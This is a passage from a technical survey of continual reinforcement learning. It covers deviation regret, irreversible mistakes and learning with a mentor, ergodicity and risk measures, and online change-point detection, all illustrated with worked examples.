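Elelimy and colleagues use a world with two states and two actions to show how their measure differs from policy regret. STAY gives a reward of 2 in state 2, where the agent starts, and 1 in state 1. SWITCH moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of −10. The discount factor is 1/2, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 2.

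| Starting from | Plan | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | Stay forever | 4 |
| State 1 | Stay forever | 2 |
| State 1 | Switch back, then stay forever | −10 + ½ × 4 = −8 |

An agent that knew all this would never leave state 2. But an agent that never explored would do badly in a similar world where state 1 gave much higher rewards, so a good learner will eventually enter state 1. Policy regret still compares it with an agent that spent its whole life in state 2. Deviation regret compares the 2 it can get by staying with the −8 it would get by switching back, so switching would be no improvement. Elelimy and colleagues think the second comparison makes more sense, since the agent can't undo having left.

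It can go back, however, and whether it should depends on the discount factor. Switching back is better when

$$-10+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives −10 + 12γ > 1, so γ must be above 11/12, or about 0.917. Above that value, deviation regret also counts against an agent that stays in state 1.

The example is therefore about impatience more than irreversibility. The environment is communicating, and without discounting it would take the agent 12 steps to recover the reward lost in switching back. Switching back would also be better under the average-reward criterion. Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that the discount factor matters a great deal, which they see as a reason to doubt that discounting is futile in continuing tasks. The proof that discounting doesn't affect the ranking of policies relies on a stable long-run pattern of visits,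 which a history process need not have. But someone then has to decide how patient the agent should be, and that decision can turn a failure into a success.

### The Continuing Swimmer experiment

To try the measure on a neural network, Elelimy and colleagues removed the resets from Swimmer, a standard simulation in which a jointed body earns reward for moving forward. They trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on its usual settings for such tasks. The agents differed only in their random seeds. All learned for a while and then failed, and none was still learning after 20 million steps.

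A falling average reward shows that an agent has failed, but not whether it could have avoided failing. The researchers therefore used checkpoints, copies of each agent's network saved at different points in its life, as the set of deviations. They picked the best checkpoint for each agent and sampled the return it would have earned from various points in that agent's history. Once an agent had failed, its best checkpoint almost always did better than the agent. The network could therefore represent a good policy, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

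The paper doesn't explain how the researchers returned to those past points. Importance sampling could hardly have provided the samples. With PPO's discount factor of 0.99, a reward is discounted by 99% only after about 460 steps, and even a lowest action probability of 0.5 would allow importance weights of around $10^{138}$ over that many steps. The theorem also assumes a finite list of actions, while Swimmer's actions are continuous forces. The obvious alternative is to restore saved states of the simulator and run the checkpoint from there, which an agent with one lifetime can't do. The experiment supports deviation regret as a diagnosis that a researcher can make with a simulator, but it isn't evidence that an agent could make it for itself.

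The choice of deviations also limits what the test can detect. An agent that never learned to swim would have no good checkpoints, so its regret against them would be close to zero. The agents tested here were once competent, so their earlier checkpoints are a useful comparison.

An independent study makes the cause of the failure less clear. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on Swimmer without resets, giving each algorithm ten runs of 3 million steps. None of the four learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. In one TD3 run, the angle of the swimmer's front segment drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within a million steps. A full turn changes nothing physically, but the drift gave the network inputs it had never received. Converting every angle to its equivalent within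 a single turn improved DDPG by 1,608%, TD3 by 347% and SAC by 1,027%.

For those three algorithms, much of the trouble came from how the simulation reported an angle. PPO may be different, because random resets, which also keep the angle in range, improved its result by only 9%, compared with 370% or more for the others. The runs were also much shorter than those of Elelimy and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the drifting angle explains why PPO collapsed after learning successfully. Problems in the networks themselves could also have caused the collapse.

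Wan and colleagues chose Swimmer partly because an agent in it can get from almost any state to any other, so average reward is a sound measure there. They left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that can't get up after a fall, because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy when the agent can get stuck like this. An environment like Hopper, run without resets, would better test whether deviation regret adds anything to average reward.

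### Objections to the measure

Arora and colleagues' objection to external regret in environments that react also applies to deviation regret, because an agent that had applied the deviation would have met different worlds. Elelimy and colleagues reply that deviation regret still has a clear interpretation as how much the agent would have preferred the deviation in the worlds it actually met. They compare this to off-policy learning, where researchers evaluate one policy from the states that another visited.

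Deviation regret can correctly show that an agent is doing badly without showing what it should do instead. Suppose an environment pays 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and the agent always plays A. From any point in its history, the deviation "always play B" would earn 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so the deviation regret is 1 in every world. But always playing B is no better as a lifelong policy than always playing A. The agent should alternate between the two, which would earn 1 at every step.

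Another objection is that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Elelimy and colleagues concede this and defend it with an example. An agent's first action is LEFT or RIGHT. LEFT leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and RIGHT leads to endless games of Go against a strong but beatable opponent. The agent has no way to know which action leads to which game. If agents are ranked by total reward, one that happens to go left will rank above a far more capable learner that goes right, even if that learner eventually wins most of its games. Deviation regret measures only whether each agent adapted to the games it got. Comparing the agents' regrets means little because they played different games.

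Total reward here depends mostly on one blind choice, and a company can't use deviation regret to decide which of two agents to deploy. Elelimy and colleagues think a partial ranking may be possible, and accept that benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted reward. A benchmark could also start both agents from the same set of histories and compare their rewards from there, but that again requires a simulator.

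The most serious objection is that the measure may favour places where there is nothing to learn. If every policy earns the same, regret is zero, so an agent could score well by getting stuck in such a place. Elelimy and colleagues answer that the horizon *H* can grow slowly over the agent's life. Once *H* is long enough to include the escape, a deviation that leaves will earn more, and the agent will have regret for staying. If no deviation earns more, the agent is already doing the best it can in the world it has reached.

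A longer horizon is not enough if the discount factor stays fixed. In the STAY and SWITCH example with γ = 1/2, staying in state 1 remains the better plan for any *H*, because discounting makes the distant rewards too small to change the choice. Lengthening the horizon does work if γ equals 1, so that only *H* limits how far ahead the agent looks. The earlier version of the paper mentions this option in a footnote.

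Even then, the agent would have difficulty detecting the regret. Suppose getting out takes 20 steps and the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. At the growth rate in the second theorem's proof, the horizon reaches 20 only after about $10^{24}$ steps. If an agent has destroyed every way out, its regret is zero by design, which is hard to accept when the loss was catastrophic.

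### Later work and the missing algorithm

Elelimy and colleagues provide a measure and an estimator, but no algorithm that drives deviation regret to zero and no proof that one exists for every environment. For a horizon of one step, bandit algorithms already do this, since the measure then reduces to external regret. Whether any algorithm can do it for longer horizons is an open question, and the case for calling deviation regret a standard of rational learning depends on the answer. Policy regret failed as a general standard because no agent can guarantee driving it to zero.

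Behdin and colleagues recommend the measure to other researchers but point out that much of the theory is missing. The standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Markov property, and researchers still have to work out which results hold in a history process.

Practice has changed less than theory. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for continual learning in which an agent gathers mushrooms in a world that never resets. Elelimy and Martha White worked on both this paper and the deviation regret paper, yet *Forager* models the world as an MDP with hidden information and scores agents by their average reward over a lifetime. That choice is reasonable for this world because its edges wrap around and its mushrooms grow back, so an agent can recover from its mistakes. It also shows that the older foundations remain convenient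 even for researchers who have argued against them.

Other proposals define the goal of a continual learner differently. The interactivity measure of Lewandowski and colleagues rewards an agent for continuing to adapt, whatever the task. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also allows environments that depend on the whole history. It sets aside the difficulties of learning by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner with broad prior beliefs, and looks for good objectives for such an agent.

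The closest parallel is *MemPrice* (2026), which describes a method for deciding what a long-running agent should keep when its storage is limited. An agent has to discard details before it knows which ones it will need, while a comparator with hindsight keeps the right ones. *MemPrice* proves that any method with limited storage and no knowledge of the future therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time in the worst case, even if it estimates the usefulness of each item perfectly. The paper then switches to a comparator that makes each choice from the state the method actually reached. This isolates the quality of each storage decision but, as the paper notes, leaves out the long-term loss from having reached those states.

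## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of averages in one lifetime

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, a state where every later step gives a high reward, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives a low one. The agent can't leave either state, and it can't tell from what it has observed which action leads where. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why an agent without resets can't learn safely by trial and error alone.

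Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. No learner can guarantee a high reward, because swapping the two actions gives a world that looks identical until the agent acts. In at least one of the two worlds, the agent therefore enters Hell with a probability of at least one half. For the same reason, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary, as Arora and colleagues proved.

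Always choosing a safe action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third action is known to be safe and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that always chooses it never enters Hell, but it gets only half the reward it would have received in Heaven. Every untried action in an unknown world presents this dilemma, because the agent doesn't know whether the action is too valuable to ignore or too dangerous to try.

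### Assumptions that remove the dilemma

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by the assumption it makes to get around the problem:

- All errors are recoverable. The environment resets from time to time, or the agent can get from any state to any other. Plaut and colleagues also include here any measure that compares the agent with alternatives only on the states the agent itself reached.
- The agent has prior knowledge. It knows which actions cause a catastrophe, or it starts with a safe policy and also gets periodic resets.
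- The agent has outside help. It can ask a mentor what to do.

Prior knowledge works for hazards that engineers foresaw. They can give a factory robot a list of forbidden positions, but an agent in an unpredictable world will meet dangers that nobody foresaw.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

If an agent is judged only on how it acts in the states it reaches, it counts as a success even after entering Hell, because all actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

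Their objection applies to asymptotic optimality, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed for agents in very general environments. It requires that

$$V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history the agent has produced by time *t*. $V^\pi$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, rescaled so that values at different ages are comparable, and $V^*$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same history. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ to vanish in every environment of a class, and weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap to vanish. Lattimore and Hutter themselves pointed out the flaw that an agent would count as optimal even after walking into an inescapable "hell". They thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where agents can't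 return.

Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. In one environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must at some point stop playing long runs of "down". A second environment is identical, except that a long run of "down" after that point makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never finds this out. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no agent can be strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments, though their proof covers only agents whose history fully determines their next action. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented Inq, an agent that explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment if its planning horizon stays bounded.

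*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless its environment offers a way to get near-maximal reward forever. Any behaviour the agent neglects might unlock a large reward in some environment, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of those behaviours destroys it 1% of the time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would lose most of its other abilities too. An agent that falls into a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal, and the exploration required for asymptotic optimality can lead it into one.

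Deviation regret also compares alternatives from the history the agent has reached, so the same objection applies. Suppose the agent enters Hell on its first step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a long evaluation horizon. In its first world, the deviation that leads to Heaven would have earned 9 more. In every later world, all policies earn nothing, so no deviation helps. Because the mistake counts in only one world out of a thousand, the deviation regret over 1,000 steps averages 0.009, and it keeps shrinking as the agent gets older. An agent that had chosen Heaven would have earned 999 more in total over those steps.

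Elelimy and colleagues argue that an agent should be judged only by the worlds it got. This is convincing if the agent chose blindly, but much weaker if it had a warning, such as a sign on the door or a mentor it could have asked. An agent that ignored the warning gets the same 0.009 as one that was merely unlucky. Looking at the regret in each world separately would reveal the step at which the agent went wrong, but it still wouldn't distinguish recklessness from bad luck.

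### Environments that forgive

Whether an agent is judged on its whole life or only from its current situation onward matters only if early mistakes have lasting effects. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, work out how far an environment must allow recovery from mistakes. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the agent can still reach the best possible long-run average reward. This is a weaker requirement than returning to an earlier state, since the agent only has to get back to the same level of reward.

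Recovery also has to be fast. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives 0, except that its reward may rise to 2 once the agent has played it more times in a row than it has ever played A. After 1,000 rounds of A, the agent needs 1,001 rounds of B to find out. If B's reward stays at 0, the test has halved the agent's average reward. B's reward may still rise after the agent has played A more often, so the agent has to repeat the test with ever longer runs of B. Ryabko and Hutter prove that no agent achieves the best long-run average in every environment of this family.

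An environment is value-stable if the cost of recovering from *k* bad actions grows more slowly than *k*. For example, the cost could grow as the square root of *k*, reaching 1,000 after a million bad actions. For any countable class of value-stable environments, a single agent can provably achieve the best long-run average in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, an agent can repeatedly get close to the best average but may keep falling below it in between. Finite communicating MDPs are value-stable, as are forecasting tasks in which the predictions don't affect the outcomes. In value-stable environments, the best long-run average is the same from every history, so an agent that does as well as possible from its current situation also does as well as possible over its whole life.

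For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter propose a fallback standard, which is the average reward an agent can still achieve after any finite sequence of actions, however bad. This standard is useful when the agent can still earn some reward after falling into the worst trap. In the Heaven or Hell environment, the standard equals the reward in Hell, so every agent meets it.

### Learning from a mentor

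An agent with a mentor can learn about a dangerous action without trying it, but it still has to decide when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.

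A low average risk is not enough when the agent cannot recover from a single catastrophe. If an agent takes a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each of *T* steps, the average risk tends to zero as *T* grows, but so does the chance of survival. With 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of surviving them all is below one in $10^{43}$. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own must therefore tend to zero as *T* grows.

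In the 2025 paper, the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, gets no resets and never observes a reward. At each step it sees a state, which is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and may ask the mentor to demonstrate an action. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action *a* in state *s*, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two states *s* and *s′*

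$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Borrowing the mentor's action from a state at distance *d* therefore adds a risk of at most *L* times *d*. The agent uses this as follows:

1. It predicts which action the mentor would take in the current state.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it asked for help before, it looks for the nearest one in which the mentor took that action.
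3. If that state is more than ε (epsilon) away, or if there is none, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor shows.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time, to improve its predictions.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

- From constant to occasional feedback. Known algorithms learn to predict a mentor's actions if they see the right answer after every step. If the agent instead learns from about *k* random queries in *T* steps, it makes at most *T*/*k* times as many wrong predictions as such an algorithm would make in *k* steps.
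- From prediction to safety. A wrong prediction that passes the distance test adds a risk of at most *L*ε, so the total added risk is at most *L*ε times the number of wrong predictions. The distance test itself requires up to the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ queries, because the agent has to cover the space with familiar states.
- From safety to reward. The agent's regret is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on its added risk. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues separate the loss from being in worse states than the mentor from the loss due to worse actions in those states.

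Regret here is policy regret with the mentor as the comparator. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor would have entered Heaven therefore has a regret of *T* − 1. With the best choice of *k* and ε, both regret and the number of queries are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret vanishes and the agent asks for help less and less often. In high dimensions this takes very long:

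| Dimensions | Order of the bound for a million steps | Steps until it falls to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 320,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 530,000 | $10^{22}$ |

With ten dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, the agent asks for help in about 530,000 of its first million steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, though an agent may summarise it in far fewer. The bound has the same exponent as an earlier one for environments where the agent can always recover, so the slow progress is due to the number of dimensions rather than to irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of queries.

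The result has other limits. The agent has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. It learns to do nearly as well as its mentor, who may be mediocre. The environment's rules and the mentor's policy are fixed, so the theorem covers irreversible harm but not a changing world. Making time part of the state doesn't directly solve this, because the bound on queries grows with the *n*-th power of the greatest distance between states the agent visits, and that distance would then keep growing as time passes.

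Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with an agent called Mentee, which also leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. But the performance guarantee compares the two from the history Mentee has already reached, so an early disaster would not count against Mentee. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee covers the agent's whole life, so it is an answer to Heaven or Hell.

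### A bet with a rising mean and a falling median

The mentor theorem concerns expected reward, as do most results in reinforcement learning. An expected value is an average over many possible lives, and an agent gets only one of them. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a repeated bet. In each round, the agent's stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, depending on the flip of a fair coin.

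If the agent stakes all its wealth, each round multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6, which is 1.05 on average. After 100 rounds, the mean is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131 times the original wealth. The median run has 50 wins and 50 losses. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005 times the original wealth. The mean is so high because a few agents become extremely rich. Only about 14% of agents are ahead after 100 rounds, and about 1% reach the mean.

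A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single long run equals the average over many runs at one moment. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic. The physicist Ole Peters argued in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that economists often use the average over many runs where a person living through one run should care about the average over time. For a bet that multiplies wealth, Peters recommends maximising the long-run growth rate, which is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. If *f* is the share of wealth that the agent stakes, the growth rate is

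$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f)$$

It is highest at *f* = 0.25. The results after 100 rounds are:

| Share staked | Mean | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1.0 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |

In this game, an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything. Baumann and colleagues report that the learning algorithm PPO, trained on the game, did better than that but still ended with less wealth than it started with.

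### The reply from expected utility

Someone who accepts expected-utility theory can reply that it recommends maximising expected utility, not expected money, and that utility may rise more slowly than wealth. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the agent stakes 25%, as Peters advises. The same reply works in reinforcement learning, where the designer chooses the reward. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, maximising the expected sum of rewards leads to the same stake. On this view, the fault lies in using money as the reward rather than in taking expectations.

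The two views differ when utility isn't logarithmic. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth would stake 50%. On Peters's criterion this is a mistake, because the agent's wealth doesn't grow in the long run. Under expected-utility theory it is a legitimate preference for a larger chance of a very large gain. The growth-rate argument is strongest when the agent will play many rounds, because the growth rate describes the long run. An agent that will play only twice needs some other reason to prefer 25% to 50%.

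Baumann and colleagues' other example gives less reason to abandon expected reward. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The average per trip is misleading here. Over the robot's whole life, the direct route earns an expected total of at most 8,910 points, because the robot survives only 99 trips on average. The safe route earns 4 points per step indefinitely. Its expected total is higher for any life longer than about 1,900 steps, so an agent that maximises expected lifetime reward would already choose the safe route.

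The expected value also remains useful for decisions in Heaven or Hell. With equal chances, the expected reward is 0.5 a step, although every agent gets either 1 or 0. An agent offered a 90% chance of Heaven instead of a 50% chance should still take it, because that raises the expected reward to 0.9 a step. But non-ergodicity makes the expected value hard to estimate from one life, since ending up in Heaven doesn't show whether the agent's chance of getting there was 50% or 90%.

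### Risk measures for continual learning

An agent may also want to avoid bad outcomes more than maximizing expected reward would require. It can do this by using a risk measure, which reduces a distribution of outcomes to a single number. One example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask which risk measures suit an agent that never stops learning. They require that the agent be able to compute the risk from a finite memory and that new observations be able to change its assessment indefinitely.

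The usual risk measures fail these conditions. A static measure assesses the total reward at one fixed time. Observations after that time can't affect it, and moving that time to infinity would require infinite memory. A nested measure builds up the risk backwards from the future, step by step, and requires the agent's ranking of outcomes by risk to stay consistent over time. Rojas and Lee argue that this prevents the agent from revising its ranking in response to new information. They propose ergodic risk measures, which the agent can compute from a recent stretch of its history and which allow the ranking to change. One such measure is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's reward.

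The first experiment used a small task with two states. Rewards in the blue state cluster around −1.0 and −0.2 with equal probability, and rewards in the red state cluster around −0.7. The blue state has the better average reward, −0.6, but the worst tenth of its rewards average about −1.07, compared with −0.79 for the red state. The agent first assessed the worst 90% of rewards and then, after 50,000 steps, only the worst 10%. Over 50 runs, it learned to stay in the blue state and then moved to the red state after the change. In a second task, the rewards changed twice, and the agent found the better state each time. The agent could always move between the states, so these experiments show that it can adapt its attitude to risk but don't test whether it can avoid irreversible harm.

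The theory has the same gap. Rojas and Lee model a changing world as a sequence of MDPs and assume each is unichain or communicating. The agent may never return to an earlier MDP, but the switches depend only on time, not on the agent's actions. A robot that breaks itself, or an agent that chooses between Heaven and Hell, doesn't fit this model. Measuring risk one step at a time can also hide ruin, because it doesn't distinguish bad rewards scattered across a lifetime from bad rewards that arrive together at its end.

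Rojas and Lee answer Elelimy and colleagues by proving that ergodicity-like assumptions don't rule out continual learning. Their example has only one state, so every state is trivially reachable, but the better of its two actions keeps alternating, so the best agent has to keep switching. They also describe a world with two states that the agent can never move between, in which the rewards keep changing. Continual learning can therefore be necessary whether or not the agent can reach every state.

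This is correct, but it doesn't address Elelimy and colleagues' main concern, which is how to judge an agent that can't go back. The one-state example also depends on the choice of basis. Its rewards follow a regular cycle, so an agent with a clock could handle them with a fixed policy. Rojas and Lee make the point better when they remark that a small agent in a large stationary world must keep relearning.

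The word "ergodic" also has different meanings in the two papers. Rojas and Lee call an MDP ergodic if it is unichain or communicating. Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if their average over time equals their average across runs. In the one-state example, an agent that always picks the same action earns the same reward in every run at a given step, but that reward changes with the phase of the cycle, so the average across runs at that step differs from the average over time. The example is therefore ergodic by Rojas and Lee's definition but not by Baumann and colleagues'.

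## How an agent can detect that its assumptions have failed

A learner can update its beliefs by a sound rule and still be wrong for a long time if the rule rests on a false assumption. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips and then changes, so that it lands heads only 10% of the time. A learner who assumes the coin is fixed estimates the chance of heads by a running average of all the flips, which would be the best use of the data if the assumption were true. After the change, the estimate takes about 1,000 more flips to fall from 90% to 50%.

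A second learner assumes a 1/1,000 chance that the coin changes before each flip, and knows that a changed coin would land heads 10% of the time. A tail is nine times as likely from the changed coin as from the old one, so each tail multiplies the odds of a change by nine, and each head divides them by nine. Four tails in a row raise the probability of a change from almost nothing to 88%, and the estimated chance of heads drops to about 0.2. The changed coin produces four tails in a row 66% of the time, and otherwise the learner needs a few more flips.

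The exact probability that a learner assigns to a change matters little, as long as it isn't zero, in which case the learner will never conclude that the coin has changed. A learner who puts it at one in a million needs only seven tails instead of four.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

The second learner had to know the new bias in advance. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, remove this requirement. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. It also needs a hazard rate *H*, the probability that a run ends at any given step. If runs last λ steps on average and their age makes no difference, *H* is 1/λ. Each new observation leads to the same steps:

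1. For each run length *r*, compute how probable the new observation was, using only the last *r* observations. Call this $\pi_r$.
2. Multiply the probability of *r* by $\pi_r(1-H)$. This is the weight of the run continuing, with length *r* + 1.
3. Multiply the probability of *r* by $\pi_r H$ and add up the results for all *r*. This is the weight of a new run, with length 0.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
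5. Add the observation to each continuing run's record, and predict the next one by averaging the predictions of all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

In the coin example, let every new run begin with all biases equally likely and set *H* to 1/1,000. If both change-detecting learners start out sure that the first 1,000 flips were a single run, an unbroken series of tails has the following effect:

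| Tails since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin: estimated chance of heads | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New bias known: probability of a change | 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| New bias unknown: probability of a change | <1% | 4% | 22% | 68% | 94% |

Not knowing the new bias costs the learner less than one extra flip here, because the change is so large.

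Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of stock returns from the 1970s, and the dates of coal-mine explosions over more than a century. In the well data, the most probable run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped, and the predictions became less certain just after each jump. They judged the results from plots and didn't compare the method with others. The computation the method needs per step grows with the number of observations, but discarding very improbable run lengths keeps the average roughly proportional to the length of a typical run.

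The method itself assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't fit a hinge that rusts gradually. It also treats each run as unrelated to earlier ones. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) points out that such methods can't readily reuse what they learned when an old regime returns. In methods that do remember regimes, one anomalous observation can corrupt the stored description of a regime and spoil later predictions. The 2026 paper therefore limits the influence of outliers, as *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) does for a related family of methods. This probably slows the reaction to a real change, because the first observation after the change looks just like an outlier.

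### Windows, false alarms and delay

A detector can also do without a hazard rate and a model of the data. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keeps a window of recent observations and adjusts its length to the rate of change in the data. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. If two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, a standard form of the threshold is

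$$\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their sum and δ (delta) limits the rate of false alarms. With δ at 1%, ADWIN would need about 11 flips to notice that the coin had changed. It takes longer than the Bayesian learners but assumes much less. Unlike the sliding windows for bandits with a variation budget, its window has no length for a designer to choose.

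Any detector can react faster if its user tolerates more false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory of this trade-off. If false alarms may occur on average once in *M* observations, then for large *M* the shortest achievable delay is about

$$\frac{\ln M}{D},\qquad D=\sum_x f_1(x)\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions before and after the change. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence that each new observation supplies. For a coin that starts at 90% heads, the formula gives these delays in flips:

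| New chance of heads | 10% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 1,000 flips | 4 | 14 | 156 |
| One false alarm per million flips | 8 | 27 | 311 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. The size of the change matters far more.

CUSUM, a procedure from the 1950s, minimises the worst-case delay in detecting a change when the distributions before and after it are both known. It keeps a score that never falls below zero and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In the example with 10% heads, each tail adds ln 9, or 2.2, and each head subtracts 2.2. If the threshold is ln 1,000, or 6.9, a score of zero reaches it after four tails in a row. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, other procedures with the same false-alarm rate detect late changes faster, so no procedure is best for every change time.

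This standard only limits how often false alarms occur, and a detector that runs for long enough will eventually raise one. An agent that responds to an alarm by discarding what it has learned may want a stricter limit, such as a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that under such a limit the detection delay has to grow with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the distributions before and after the change are known. The 1% has to cover the agent's whole life, so less of it is available for any one moment. For the coin with 10% heads, the leading terms give a delay of about 7 flips after a thousand stable flips and about 10 after a million.

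Changes early in an agent's life cause the opposite difficulty, because an agent that doesn't yet know what is normal may take the new conditions for normal and attribute the few earlier observations to chance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves an upper limit on the probability of ever detecting such a change. If a coin of unknown bias changes from 90% to 80% heads after 20 flips, a detector whose lifetime probability of a false alarm is limited to 1% has at most a 31% probability of detecting the change, however long it runs.

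### How people and animals estimate volatility

People and animals rarely know the hazard rate and have to infer it from experience. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a familiar situation, such as the occasional tail from a coin that mostly lands heads, so an agent should give each surprise little weight. Unexpected uncertainty arises when observations clash so strongly with expectations that the situation itself has probably changed, so the agent should learn quickly. Yu and Dayan propose that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with noradrenaline. They cite an experiment in which rats given a drug that boosts noradrenaline adapted faster when the cue to a reward changed.

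In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World* (2007), Timothy Behrens and colleagues tested whether people adjust how fast they learn to how often their environment changes. Participants chose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time, but it switched every 30 or 40 trials. The researchers estimated each person's learning rate, which works like the step size of a tracking estimate. People learned faster in the volatile phase, as did a Bayesian learner that inferred the volatility from the outcomes. Brain scans showed that when people saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility. People with a stronger response had higher learning rates.

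Single outcomes were about equally noisy in both phases, so noise can't explain the difference. But participants only had to adjust how fast they learned within a task whose structure they understood. The experiment doesn't show how people notice that they have misunderstood the task itself.

### When the truth lies outside every hypothesis

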